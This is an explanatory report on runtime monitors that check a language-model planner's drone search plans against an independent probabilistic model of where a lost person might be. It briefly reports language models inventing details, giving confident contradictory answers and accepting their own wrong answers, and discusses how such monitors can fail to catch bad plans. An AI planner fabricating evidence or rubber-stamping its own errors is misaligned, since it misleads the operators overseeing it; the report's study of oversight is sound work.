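# Runtime monitors that check an AI planner's plans against an independent probabilistic model

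## Background: an AI planner, its proposal and the check before execution

A runtime monitor for an AI planner is a separate program that checks the planner's proposals before a machine carries them out. The planner may direct a drone, a warehouse robot, a car or office software. The monitors considered here estimate how likely various possibilities are, using a probabilistic model that played no part in making the plan. If the plan fits those estimates well enough, it goes ahead. Otherwise, the monitor passes it to a person or rejects it.

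The main example throughout is a search for a missing elderly man. He was wearing glasses, an orange sweater, blue plaid trousers and gym shoes, and his location was last known an hour ago. One of the small drones searching for him photographs a pair of broken glasses on a rock, and an AI system must propose where to search next. The example comes from *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a group at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana. "Cognition envelope" is the group's name for its monitor.

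Rescuers already use software to find clues in drone photographs. In July 2025 a team in the Italian Alps resumed the search for a missing climber, Nicola Ivaldo. According to India TV's *How artificial intelligence helped locate a missing Italian climber* (2026), drone pilots took more than 2,600 photographs and the software flagged dozens of anomalies, some of which needed human judgement. The team flew a drone to one of them, a red object, and confirmed that it was Ivaldo's helmet. The software in that search spotted the clue, but the Notre Dame system also works out what a clue implies and picks the next place to look, which a person cannot check just by looking at the photograph.

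### Planners and plans

In AI research, a plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the current situation to one where the goal is met, and a planner is whatever finds that sequence. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gives the example of a truck in Paris and a package bound for London. The plan is to load the package, drive to London and unload. A simple program can verify such a plan by stepping through it, because each action has fixed conditions (the truck can only drive between connected cities) and the goal is either met at the end or not.

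In the search case, the plan is a short list of search areas in order of priority. For the glasses, the planner's list included Trail-10, Trail-11 and Lake-5. These names come from a map that the system prepares from satellite images and public geographic data. The system divides the region into small grid cells, labels each cell by its terrain, and groups neighbouring cells of the same kind into patches compact enough for a drone to search. Each patch is a candidate, meaning an area the planner could have named.

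Stepping through this plan would show little more than that a drone can fly to Lake-5 and that searching it breaks no rule. Lake-5 is a poor choice only if the man is unlikely to be there, or if the flight would take too long to justify the chance of finding him. Judging the plan therefore depends on probabilities, so the monitor checks it against a probabilistic model.

The Notre Dame planner is a chain of steps run by a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write text in response to a prompt. Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues explain in *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (2025) that they chose a language model because nobody can write down beforehand what every possible object would mean for every possible search. In their simulated search for a small girl, the model rated a doll as strongly relevant and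 dismissed a pair of spectacles, which would matter a good deal in the search for the elderly man.

### Why a fluent plan can be wrong

A language model writes fluent, confident prose whether or not the content is right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace part of the problem to training and testing procedures that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also notes that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so models learn to sound as confident as possible. For someone supervising a search, a plan's confident tone is therefore poor evidence that the plan is good.

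Cleland-Huang and colleagues showed a language model a picture of a damaged blue and black bicycle lodged between rocks, told it that the missing cyclist rode a red one, and asked whether the find was relevant. The model answered yes in one response, since the damage suggested an accident despite the differences, and no in another, since the colour and the tyres did not match. Each response was a single confident sentence, so an operator who saw only the first would have had no reason to doubt it from its wording.

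Errors of this kind become more common when the instructions and the surroundings disagree. *HEAL* (2025), a study of language models that control agents in physical scenes, tried several ways of provoking mistakes, such as naming objects that were not present or removing ones that the task required. Outright contradictions between task and scene produced the most hallucination in nearly all the models. A real search has many such contradictions. A relative may misremember a jacket, or a map may show a path that washed away years ago.

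Planners also tend to produce a plan when none is possible. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) gave four models 50 tasks in ordinary language, each with a hidden formal description that a program could use to validate every action. The best configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote the whole plan in advance. When the models acted step by step, the best result was 40%, and they mostly acted without inspecting the current state. Ten of the tasks had no solution, and the models recognised this in under 10% of episodes. At least one of the four models was small and old, so the exact figures will not carry over to the strongest systems. But a planner with the same tendency will probably name a search area even when a clue doesn't point to any particular one.

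### The clue analysis pipeline, stage by stage

The Notre Dame group calls its chain of language-model steps the clue analysis pipeline. In this report, "planner" means the whole chain, although the group calls one of its stages the "Task Planner". When detection software on the drone spots a possible clue, the system estimates where the object is and sends a single image frame to the pipeline.

The Captioner turns the image into a short structured description: a pair of broken glasses, on a rock, with a cracked lens. The later stages receive only text, not the image, so a mistake in the description carries through all of them.

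Current models still make such mistakes. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked 25 models what a picture or video clip implies, for instance why a person stops running after a bus. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 93.1% for people. Across all the models, the two most common causes of failure were missing the decisive visual cue and misidentifying an object, person or role. Those questions deliberately exclude plain recognition, and naming a pair of glasses is much easier. But *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of more basic visual abilities, also found that all eight models in its first round failed on 16% of the items, with counting the worst area.

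The Relevance Checker compares the caption with the description of the missing person. It also uses up to five pieces of written guidance, which the system retrieves from a collection of search-and-rescue advice. One of these is that a clue is more likely to matter if it closely matches the person's known clothing or belongings. The checker outputs a grade, from "Very High" to "None", and a sentence of reasons. It graded the glasses "High", on the grounds that the man wore glasses and that this pair "were found beside a dirt path", possibly on his route.

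Neither the caption nor the description of the man, as printed in the paper, mentions the dirt path. The published example may be abridged, or the language model may have added the path. The wording of the sentence doesn't show which happened, and the sentence is treated as fact in the next stage.

That next stage, the Task Planner, receives the grade, the reasons and a list of the terrain around the clue. The terrain list covers the area where the clue lay, the areas that touch it, and others within a set distance. The prompt also includes five pieces of planning advice. The planner then outputs the list with Trail-10, Trail-11 and Lake-5. Two of those three are trails, as one would expect if the dirt path influenced the choice, but the printed output does not include any reasons.

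Finally, the Triager assigns the new search to the drone that found the clue, puts it in a pool that all the drones share, or refers the decision to a human operator. If it refers the decision, the drone continues its current task until the operator answers. The Triager's inputs are the clue and its grade, the weather, the state of each drone, the man's last known point and the time since then. In the example, the task goes to the pool. The example's weather is both snowy and hot, so it is better read as an illustration of the format than as a record of a real mission.

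The pipeline already has a route to human review, but the same language model that produced the plan decides whether to use it. If the Relevance Checker overrates a clue, the Triager receives the inflated grade and has little basis for requesting review. The cognition envelope runs after this stage and outside the language model.

The pipeline ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. (The paper's account of its experiments has "GPT-4.0", presumably the same model.) The pipeline's accuracy is weak evidence of how a planner built on a late-2026 model would perform, because planning ability has improved quickly. In a comparison by Corrêa and colleagues on 360 formally specified tasks, GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model than GPT-4o, solved 20. GPT-5 solved 205 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best conventional planning program solved 234.

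Those tasks came with complete and correct descriptions of the world, which a search team never has. Results from simulated searches are much weaker. In *ESARBench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the best drone agent located about 14% of the victims, using clues such as tents and backpacks. The agent used Qwen3.5-Plus, which was not among the strongest language models available, and its score depended on how well it saw and flew as well as how well it planned.

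### A probability distribution over places

The monitor checks the planner's list against an estimate of where the man might be. This estimate is a probability distribution, which assigns each possible place a number between 0 and 1, with all the numbers adding up to 1. In an invented example, Trail-10 has 0.40, Trail-11 has 0.25, Lake-5 has 0.05 and the remaining areas together have 0.30. Trail-10 is then the best single place to look, even though the man is probably somewhere else. If a drone searches there thoroughly and finds nothing, Trail-10's number drops and the others rise to keep the total at 1.

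A probability distribution can strongly favor one option or rate several about equally. Cleland-Huang and colleagues give an example of each, using types of search instead of places. In the first, searching the region around the last known point has a probability of 0.65, and none of the other four types exceeds 0.12. In the second, the top four types have probabilities between 0.21 and 0.23. A planner that departs from the most probable option is making a much bolder proposal in the first example than in the second.

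The Notre Dame monitor computes its distribution without a language model, using how far the man could have travelled and what kinds of terrain tend to attract people like him.

### Checking at runtime, and the two ways to get it wrong

Developers normally test a system before deployment by running it on a set of cases and counting the errors. The resulting error rate covers only the cases they thought of, and an operator cannot use it to determine whether the current plan is wrong. A runtime check examines that plan, using the evidence available at that moment, before any drone changes course. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues present such checks as suited to systems that engineers cannot fully verify in advance. A planner that has to interpret any object on any hillside is clearly such a system.

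In a test, the developers can decide the right answer beforehand. During the search nobody knows where the man is, so the runtime monitor can only check whether the plan is reasonable given the evidence. Because a reasonable plan may still find nothing and a foolish one may succeed by luck, "good" and "bad" plans are best understood by what the evidence supported at the time, not by whether the drone found him.

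A monitor can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance is a bad plan that the monitor lets through. Suppose the man could not have reached Lake-5 because it lies across a river, but the river is missing from the monitor's map. The monitor approves the search, and a drone uses up its battery searching there. A false refusal is a good plan that the monitor stops or unnecessarily sends to a person. Suppose Trail-11 is well within the man's reach, but the monitor's model uses too slow a walking pace. The plan then waits for an operator while the drones keep searching less promising ground.

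A monitor can eliminate false acceptances by refusing every plan, or false refusals by approving every plan, but either policy maximizes the other error. How much each error matters also depends on how good the planner is. Suppose a monitor stops 80% of bad plans and 10% of good ones. If 10 of a planner's 100 plans are bad, the monitor stops 8 bad plans and 9 good ones. If a stronger planner produces only 2 bad plans in 100, the same monitor stops one or two bad plans and about ten good ones, so an operator who reviews every stopped plan will spend most of the time confirming that the planner was right.

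## What this kind of monitor is, and how it differs from other safeguards

### The formal definition

In the 2026 version of the cognition envelope paper, Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues define the monitor as an ordered list of five elements, ⟨d, e, M, s, G⟩. Here d is the candidate decision, e is the external evidence, and M is an external model that evaluates the decision against that evidence. M produces a signal, s = M(d, e), that indicates how acceptable the decision is, and the gating rule G turns the signal into a verdict.

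For the broken glasses, the five elements are:

- d is a proposal to search one named area. Each area on the planner's list gets its own verdict, so Lake-5 can fail while the trails pass.
- e consists of the man's last known point, the hour since then, his profile, the terrain map and the place where the glasses lay.
- M is the independent model of where the man might be.
- s has three parts: the area's percentile rank, its ratio to top, and the normalised entropy of the whole distribution.
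- G compares those numbers with thresholds and then accepts the area, alerts a person or rejects it.

A simpler component alongside the independent model estimates the time and battery power a search would use, so a plan to search a likely area can still fail the check if the area is too far away.

The definition is broad. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues sketch two applications in which M need not involve probabilities, though they only outline them. For a language model that proposes cancer treatments, M would look up each proposed drug in databases and clinical guidelines, and s would combine the strength of the evidence with the drug's standing in the guidelines. For drones flying in formation, M would measure the geometry of the proposed positions.

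The notation alone could describe almost any check. For a geofence, d is a flight path, M is a map of the boundary, and s is "inside" or "outside". A cognition envelope differs from other checks because its signal is meant to measure how well the evidence supports the decision. The monitors considered here also use an M that assigns probabilities to the alternatives.

### Safety envelopes

A safety envelope is a set of fixed physical or operational limits. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) write these limits as inequalities on the machine's state. For example, the distance between two aircraft in formation, minus 30 metres, must never fall below zero. They count a state as safe only if the controller can keep the machine within the limits from then on. A car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour is unsafe by this definition,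 even though it has not hit anything yet, because it cannot stop in time.

A plan can stay within the safety envelope and still be pointless. If the planner proposes searching the far bank of a river that the man could not have crossed, the safety envelope allows it because the route stays inside the geofence and well clear of the other drones. The monitor rejects it because the independent model gives almost no probability to the man being there. If the planner instead proposes searching Trail-10, the most likely area, by a route through closed airspace, the monitor approves the area and only the geofence stops the drone.

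A drone therefore needs both envelopes. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues draw the safety envelope as an outer layer around the cognition envelope. They also point out that engineers have established standards for building and certifying safety envelopes, but not yet for cognition envelopes.

### A model's critique of its own plan

Many systems have a language model review and revise its own plan. The review uses the same model and the same text that produced the plan. Suppose a plan picks Trail-11, which starts two hours' walk from where the man was an hour ago. If the text doesn't give the walking time, the plan's reasons, that the man wore glasses and that people follow trails, still seem sound on review. The monitor computes the travel time and rejects the area. Self-review can also catch mistakes that the monitor misses. If the man's family has said that he is terrified of water, a second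 reading may show that Lake-5 is a mistake, while an independent model with no variable for that fear may accept it.

Experiments show that self-critique misses many errors. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten AI agents that work by typing commands into a computer. The agents checked their answers 99.5% of the time, and about 93% of the errors they reported were real. But many wrong answers passed the check, and the agents fixed only about half of the errors they found.

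Models are more likely to accept their own mistakes than those of other models. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images, without being told which model had written each answer. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the answer was its own. At those ratios, a model that accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers would accept roughly 37% to 68% of comparable wrong answers of its own.

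Self-critique is improving. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) presents a method in which a model improves its plans using only its own critique, after earlier attempts had given discouraging results. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training in verification made even small models much more accurate at checking their solutions. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues expect self-critique to have the same faults as the planning it reviews, but they have not tested their monitor against it. The stronger argument for the monitor is that it adds a calculation the planner never made, such as the walking time.

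### Text filters and precondition checkers

A content filter classifies the text that goes into or comes out of a language model and blocks anything abusive, private or otherwise forbidden. It would pass "Search Lake-5 next" even if Lake-5 were a poor place to search, because the text contains nothing forbidden. It should block a plan to search Trail-10 while broadcasting the man's medical history over a loudspeaker. The monitor would approve that plan because it scores only the choice of Trail-10.

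An agent's written output can be much safer than its actions. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 benchmark of sixteen agents that scored 68.4% for the safety of their content and 30.4% for the safety of their behaviour. The agents are old by now, and the paper doesn't attribute the gap to any single cause.

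A symbolic precondition checker is more like the monitor because it examines actions. It tests whether each action in a plan is possible when its turn comes, as in the example of the truck and the package. In *SAGE*, Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) built one for simulated household robots in about 250 lines of code. Their checker tracks facts such as what the robot is holding and which containers are open. If a plan has the robot pick up a potato before opening the fridge, the checker blocks the action and gives the reason.

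That plan would pass a check against a probabilistic model of where people keep potatoes, since the fridge is a likely place. The check would flag a plan in which the robot walks to the bathroom, opens the cabinet and looks for the potato there. The symbolic checker would pass this second plan because all its preconditions hold.

Bui and colleagues' results fit this division of labour. Their checker blocked 206 impossible actions across four language models and 38 tasks. On a separate benchmark it removed redundant steps, but the plans came no closer to achieving the right goal. *SafeOrchestrate* (2026), which checks a language model's commands to networked devices, also made control more reliable, especially when actions had to happen in order or in response to an event. Its evaluation mostly tested preconditions and triggers, and the part that enforces wider safety constraints has so far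 run only on a worked example.

### Checking the final plan or the steps behind it

The Notre Dame monitor is a black-box check, meaning it examines only the planner's final output. A white-box check would also examine intermediate results, such as the caption and the relevance grade, before they could affect later stages.

A white-box check might catch the dirt path in the glasses example by comparing the Relevance Checker's reasons with the caption and the map, since the path appears in neither. The black-box monitor doesn't examine those reasons, so it misses the mistake if the planner still chooses areas that score well. If the areas score badly, the operator learns that the plan is weak but not which stage went wrong.

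Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues chose the black box because each stage already has some self-checking built in, and because a separate envelope for each stage would add a lot of design work and computing time. The first reason is hard to reconcile with their own view that self-critique is insufficient where the stakes are high, although the early stages did make few errors in their tests. The second reason is more persuasive. An independent model of where people walk can draw on studies of walking speed and terrain, but it is hard to say what an independent model of a photograph's meaning would draw on.

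*Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025), a paper on runtime checks for language models, notes that a model's full reasoning state is inaccessible, so a monitor has to work from the model's outputs and a few signals such as probabilities. This limit applies within each stage of the Notre Dame pipeline, but a monitor can read the intermediate results between stages because they are ordinary text.

### Where the idea came from

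The basic arrangement comes from aerospace, where engineers call it runtime assurance. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, an automatic system detected that the jet was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up.

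That system worked without any model of the pilot. Runtime assurance generally takes the main controller as it is, whether a person or a neural network, and adds a simpler mechanism that overrides it when necessary. Engineers can then verify this much smaller mechanism instead of the controller, and they needn't repeat the verification each time the controller changes. The cognition envelope keeps this separation but has no equivalent of the pull-up manoeuvre. Its gating rule can refuse Lake-5 but does not substitute a better area.

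The limits in such systems are usually known in advance. Rebguns, Green and colleagues (2009), in *Learning and Verification of Safety Parameters for Airspace Deconfliction*, worked on a problem where they were not. Military airspace managers move requested blocks of airspace so that they don't overlap, and they rely on limits that they rarely write down. The researchers' program took a record of one expert's solution and inferred a probability distribution for each limit, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. A separate checker then scored proposed plans by their expected degree of violation. For a minimum altitude, this is

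expected violation = Σ P(x) · max(0, x − v)

where v is the planned altitude and the sum runs over the possible values x of the true minimum. In their example, a plan puts a fighter at 34,000 feet. The model gives a probability of 0.125 that the minimum is 36,000 feet, and the other values in the example are lower than the planned altitude and add nothing. The expected violation is therefore 0.125 × 2,000 = 250 feet, which the checker converts to 0.041 on a scale from 0 to 1.

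This is already close to a modern monitor, since a probabilistic model scores a finished plan and a threshold determines whether it goes ahead. The measured benefit was small. Over five test cases, the system made 30 of the expert's 52 airspace moves with the learner and checker, and 27 without them. With them, it also made slightly fewer moves that the expert had not made. The comparison version lacked both the learned limits and the checker, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the final check.

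Manheim (2018) argues in *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes* that requiring a person to approve every decision slows a fast system so much that there is little point in using it. Fixed limits avoid this delay, but Manheim saw problems with both kinds then in use. Provable limits, such as a following distance that lets a car stop however hard the car in front brakes, require full knowledge of how the system behaves. Circuit breakers, which halt trading after a large price movement, don't require this knowledge but give much weaker protection.

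Manheim proposed limits that change with the circumstances, and human review only when the system detects something unusual. A regulator or an industry body could run this system instead of the company that runs the AI. Manheim knew of no such system at the time. The Notre Dame monitor also has a changing standard and selective review, but a middling score triggers the review, and an ordinary plan can still score poorly.

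### Two hard cases

A second language model that reads the plan and the evidence and rates the plan from 0 to 1 fits the five-element definition, with that model as M. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues put such judges in a different category because they say judges typically don't check a decision against evidence from the situation. But a judge could receive the map, the elapsed time and the last known point, so that objection applies to how judges are usually used, not to the method itself.

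A rating alone is not a probabilistic model, because it doesn't show how likely the other areas are. A judge that had to divide a total probability of 1 among all the areas would qualify. Its verdict would be less useful the more it shared the planner's errors. A fresh copy of the planner's own model would be a poor choice, because the models in *Verification Mirage* favoured their own wrong answers even in a new context with the authorship hidden.

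The other hard case is a planner that consults the monitor's model while planning. If the planner proposes the model's three most probable areas, the monitor will approve the plan almost automatically. The model is still a separate program, but it helped to make the plan, so the monitor's approval adds hardly any evidence that the plan is good. If the model's map lacks a river, the planner will send the drone to the wrong side and the monitor will approve the plan.

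Bui and colleagues' precondition checker similarly raised the share of steps that the simulator accepted by 0.107 for a planner with no checks of its own, but by only 0.016 for their own planner, which already used the same rules while planning. The smaller gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

Giving the planner access to the model isn't necessarily bad, since the plans may well be better. The final check can also still be of some use. In the system that Rebguns and colleagues worked on, three planners could use the learned limits, but each solved only part of the problem. Partial plans that were acceptable separately could conflict once another component had merged them, and only a check of the merged plan would reveal the conflict. The Notre Dame monitor gives a separate verdict for each area, so it would have little of this advantage.

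### Whether one layer of checks can be enough

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single layer of checks can make a language-model agent safe, however well engineers build it. In their example, a care-home robot is told to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00 and not to disturb anyone who is resting. Before the robot observes anything, a check can compare the plan with the instructions and the rules, and reject a visit during rest hours. Once the robot has information about the building, a check can find that Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure. Only a check that runs while the robot is moving can stop it for a resident who steps into the corridor.

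The proof uses pairs of cases that a given check cannot distinguish. For example, the plan and instructions may be the same on two occasions, but Room 15 is open on one and closed on the other. A check that has only the plan and the instructions must give the same verdict both times, so one verdict is wrong. The same reasoning applies when the building is in the same state both times but the robot's movements differ. Bensalem and colleagues conclude that a safe design needs at least three separately certified stages.

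They also calculate how reliable the layers are together. If the three layers work with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, their chances of failure add up to 0.23, so all three work at least 77% of the time, whether or not their failures are related. If the middle layer's probability drops to 0.75, the guarantee falls to 62%, and raising the other two to 0.99 brings it back only to 73%.

Bensalem and colleagues are right on their central point, that a check cannot use information that does not exist yet. Their claim that there must be three layers is less secure, because it follows from requiring each kind of safety to have its own certificate at its own moment. They count a single program that does all three jobs in sequence as a three-layer design with hidden boundaries, so it is hard to imagine a working system that would contradict the claim.

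The paper's probabilities are illustrative. It reports no experiments, and its authors acknowledge that nobody can yet estimate such figures reliably for language-model agents. The paper also presents one formula, which adds the chances that pairs of layers fail together, as a lower bound on safety, but it is an upper bound. With the paper's own figures, it gives 0.830, which is higher than the 0.826 from the exact formula.

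A probabilistic monitor for a drone search would belong mainly to the middle stage, because it needs information about the world but runs before the drone acts. However, it would judge whether a plan is likely to waste time, which none of the three layers does. A search of Lake-5 can follow the operator's instructions, take place in permitted conditions and end without a collision, but still waste an hour. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that their design certifies safety and not performance, and that a layer that blocked every action would pass.

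Their argument about timing also applies to the monitor. Suppose it approves Trail-10, and another drone finds the man's orange sweater two kilometres away while the first drone is still on its way. The approval reflected the evidence at the time, but the monitor now has to score the plan again.

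## How an independent probabilistic model is built: the lost-person example

The monitor needs a model that can change during the search, so that it can score Trail-10 again after another drone finds the sweater. The Notre Dame model estimates the probability that the man is in a given part of the search region. It calculates this probability, called the probability of area, from how easily he could have reached that part and how strongly its terrain attracts people like him.

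Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues summarise the model but leave out its full mathematics, including the walking speeds and the strength of each attraction, so the worked examples here use invented numbers.

### Terrain, travel time and attraction

The map's terrain labels come from a neural network that classifies satellite images and from US Geological Survey data on roads, trails, water and elevation. Where the two disagree, the system uses the survey's label if it is reliable, and the network's if the survey data are missing or out of date.

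The system uses k-means, a standard method, to split large stretches of one terrain into search areas. K-means places a chosen number of centre points, assigns each cell to the nearest one, and moves each centre to the middle of its cells. It repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. In one of the group's test regions, it split a large tract of low vegetation into several numbered areas.

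To estimate which cells the person could have reached, the model connects each cell to its eight neighbours. The time to walk between two neighbouring cells is the distance between their centres divided by the person's walking speed, which depends on the terrain, slope and any water, and on the person's age, fitness and exposure to the weather. If the cells are 30 metres wide, a man takes 27 seconds per cell on a trail at 4 km/h and 72 seconds in thick woodland at 1.5 km/h. The program then finds the quickest route from the last known point to every cell. A river can force a long detour, so a place 300 metres away may be two hours' walk.

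The model converts the travel time to each cell c into a weight, R(c). Cells that the man could have reached in the elapsed time get a high weight. Beyond that, the weight falls smoothly instead of dropping to zero, because nobody knows his exact pace or departure time. In the example below, the weight is 1 for up to 60 minutes' travel and then e^(−(t − 60)/20), where t is the travel time in minutes. It falls to 0.37 at 80 minutes and 0.05 at 120 minutes.

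The second weight, affinity A(c), represents the pull of features such as roads, shorelines, woodland edges and buildings. The model has 11 feature types, each with its own strength. It uses radial basis functions, which depend only on distance and here are highest at the feature and decline smoothly away from it. A cell's affinity is the product of its values for all the features. Each function presumably levels off at a neutral value such as 1. If the functions fell to zero instead, a cell beside a trail would have almost no affinity just because it was far from any building.

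The probability of each cell is proportional to R(c) × A(c). With an hour elapsed, four cells might look like this:

| Cell | Travel time | R(c) | A(c) | R(c) × A(c) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near trail | 30 min | 1.00 | 3 | 3.00 | 0.58 |
| Woodland | 50 min | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Far trail | 80 min | 0.37 | 3 | 1.11 | 0.21 |
| Lake shore, behind a river | 120 min | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

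The products add up to 5.21, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The lake shore is more attractive than the woodland but has a much lower probability because of the detour. If the river were missing from the map and the shore seemed to be ten minutes' walk away, its probability would be 0.28 instead of 0.02.

The distribution also spreads out with time. After 90 minutes the man could have reached the far trail, so the near and far trails would each have a probability of 0.40. The woodland would fall to 0.13 and the shore would rise to 0.06.

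### Multiplying or averaging the estimates

When weights are multiplied, one very low weight can almost rule out a cell. In *Terrain-Aware Thompson Sampling for Multi-Drone Search and Rescue*, Gagnon Souleiman and Beltrame (2026) instead average five estimates, each with a weight of 0.2. The estimates are based on distance from the last known location, elevation, watersheds, direction of travel and distance from linear features such as roads. Gagnon Souleiman and Beltrame describe equal weights as a reasonable default when no weights have been learned from data.

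In the four-cell example, rescaling the R and A columns to add up to 1 and averaging them would give the lake shore 0.12 instead of 0.02. The higher value is better if the river has a ford that the map doesn't show, and worse if the river is impassable. A monitor that uses the product would be more likely to stop a plan to search the shore, so it depends more on an accurate map of barriers.

Multiplication can also count the same attraction twice. A path along a lake shore gets one boost for the path and another for the shore, even if people go there only to follow the path. In *SAREnv*, an open benchmark for drone searches, Grøntved, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues (2025) use only the highest value where features overlap. They acknowledge that their map may therefore undervalue places where several attractive features meet.

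### An area's score: sum or average

The planner names areas rather than individual cells, so the model has to combine the probabilities of the cells in each area. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues calculate two figures for each area κ. The first, p(κ), is the sum of its cells' probabilities, which is what "probability of area" usually means. The second, q(κ), is the average probability per unsearched cell, rescaled so that the values for all areas sum to 1. The ratio to top and the normalised entropy both use q(κ).

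This choice can reverse the order of two areas. In the invented distribution used earlier, Trail-10 had a probability of 0.40 and Lake-5 had 0.05. If Trail-10 has 80 cells and Lake-5 has five, their averages per cell are 0.005 and 0.010, so Lake-5 scores twice as high even though the man is eight times as likely to be on Trail-10. If every cell takes the same time to search, the five cells at Lake-5 cover a probability of 0.05, while five average cells on Trail-10 cover 0.025.

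Search theorists call this probability density. *Lost Person Behavior*, a 2008 handbook by the search researcher Robert Koester, traces the idea to Bernard Koopman, who divided each area's probability by its size in his work on search during the Second World War. Density is the right measure for deciding where to fly for the next few minutes, as long as the area is quick to reach. The monitor's separate cost check has to account for travel.

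The average has its own weakness because it depends on where k-means puts the boundaries. A promising trail junction inside a large, otherwise unpromising area barely raises that area's average. The same junction would score well as its own small area, although the man would be no more likely to be there.

### Updating the model with new evidence

When a relevant clue turns up, the Notre Dame model raises the probability that the man is nearby or somewhere he could easily have reached from there. In the group's tests, this update made the monitor approve more of the planner's proposals. It also follows ordinary search practice, in which a significant clue such as a wallet or a parked car can establish a new last known point, according to dbS-SAR's handbook.

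Suppose the broken glasses lay on the far side of the river, near the lake shore. If they belong to the missing man, he must have crossed the river, and the shore's probability might rise from 0.02 to 0.60. If they belong to someone else, it should stay at 0.02. With a 70% chance that they are his, the shore's new probability is 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.02, or about 0.43. In the Notre Dame system, the planner judges whether a clue is relevant, so a mistake in that judgement can affect the monitor too.

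A directional clue, such as a line of footprints, should raise the probability of the places ahead of it relative to those behind. Suppose prints between the two trail cells lead towards the far one, and such prints would be three times as likely if the man were there as if he were in any other cell. Multiplying the far trail cell's probability of 0.21 by three and rescaling raises it to 0.44, while the near trail cell's falls from 0.58 to 0.41. The Notre Dame group used only clothing, personal items and other visible signs such as smoke in its tests, and deferred footprints and crushed grass to future work.

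Searching an area and finding nothing is also evidence, but its strength depends on how well the drone can see. Suppose a drone searches the near trail and would have an 80% chance of spotting the man if he were there. Bayes' rule gives the new probability as the chance that he is there and the drone misses him, divided by the total chance of finding nothing:

P(near trail | nothing found) = 0.58 × 0.20 / (1 − 0.58 × 0.80) = 0.116 / 0.536 ≈ 0.22

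The other cells keep the same proportions to one another. The woodland's probability rises to 0.35, the far trail's to 0.39 and the lake shore's to 0.04, so the far trail becomes the best place to look next.

With a detection chance of only 40%, the near trail would fall to 0.45 and remain the best choice. Gagnon Souleiman and Beltrame used a similar detection chance in their simulations because of tree cover. They also weighted each observation by 1 − 0.665 × f, where f is the fraction of the ground hidden by trees. A look at completely covered ground therefore counts about a third as much as a look at open ground.

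Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues don't describe their update as strictly Bayesian. It averages over unsearched cells, so ground a drone has already covered doesn't count in an area's favor. That is reasonable for an open field, but in forest it could lead the monitor to approve too few second searches.

### The earlier version, from May 2025

The group's previous model had five types of search: trails, shelters, waterways, contours and the general region. Cleland-Huang and colleagues used Bayes' rule to calculate the starting probabilities from the lost person's profile, the terrain, the weather and the light. The probability tables for this calculation came from documented patterns of lost-person behaviour, supplemented by assumptions based on search expertise.

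New evidence then multiplied the probability of one search type by 1 + γ, and the model rescaled all five probabilities to sum to 1. For a clue, γ was a weighted average of its relevance and two measures of confidence in it. The calculation used 0.8 for a "High" grade from the language model, 0.4 for "Medium" and 0.1 for "Low". If a trail search had a probability of 0.12 and a clue gave a γ of 0.8, the new probability would be 0.12 × 1.8 / 1.096, or about 0.20.

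This has the same form as Bayes' rule, but γ for a clue cannot exceed 1, so a clue that matches perfectly can at most double the weight of a search type. Footprints that lead into a shelter should have a much larger effect.

For a fruitless search, γ was the negative of the fraction of the relevant area that the drones had covered. This matches Bayes' rule if the drones never miss anyone and the probability is spread evenly over the area. However, the model could delay the update until coverage reached a minimum, such as 60%, to avoid abandoning a strategy too early. A region search with a probability of 0.65 would stay at 0.65 until coverage reached 60%, then drop at once to about 0.43.

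Operators could understand the older model easily and could adjust or reset a strategy by hand. But it could not distinguish Trail-10 from Trail-11, since both belonged to a trail search. It would have rated a two-hour walk and a ten-minute walk equally if both followed trails. The 2026 model can evaluate a particular destination, but it needs a detailed map and a way to estimate travel times.

### Where the numbers come from

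For walking speeds, Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues cite Koester's handbook and a 1993 report by the geographer Waldo Tobler. For the attraction of terrain features, they cite a 2015 report by Matt Jacobs, a software engineer and member of two mountain-rescue teams. Searchers often judge features such as streams and ridges by intuition. In *Terrain Based Probability in SAR*, a webinar for rescuers, Jacobs presents research on how to assign probabilities to them.

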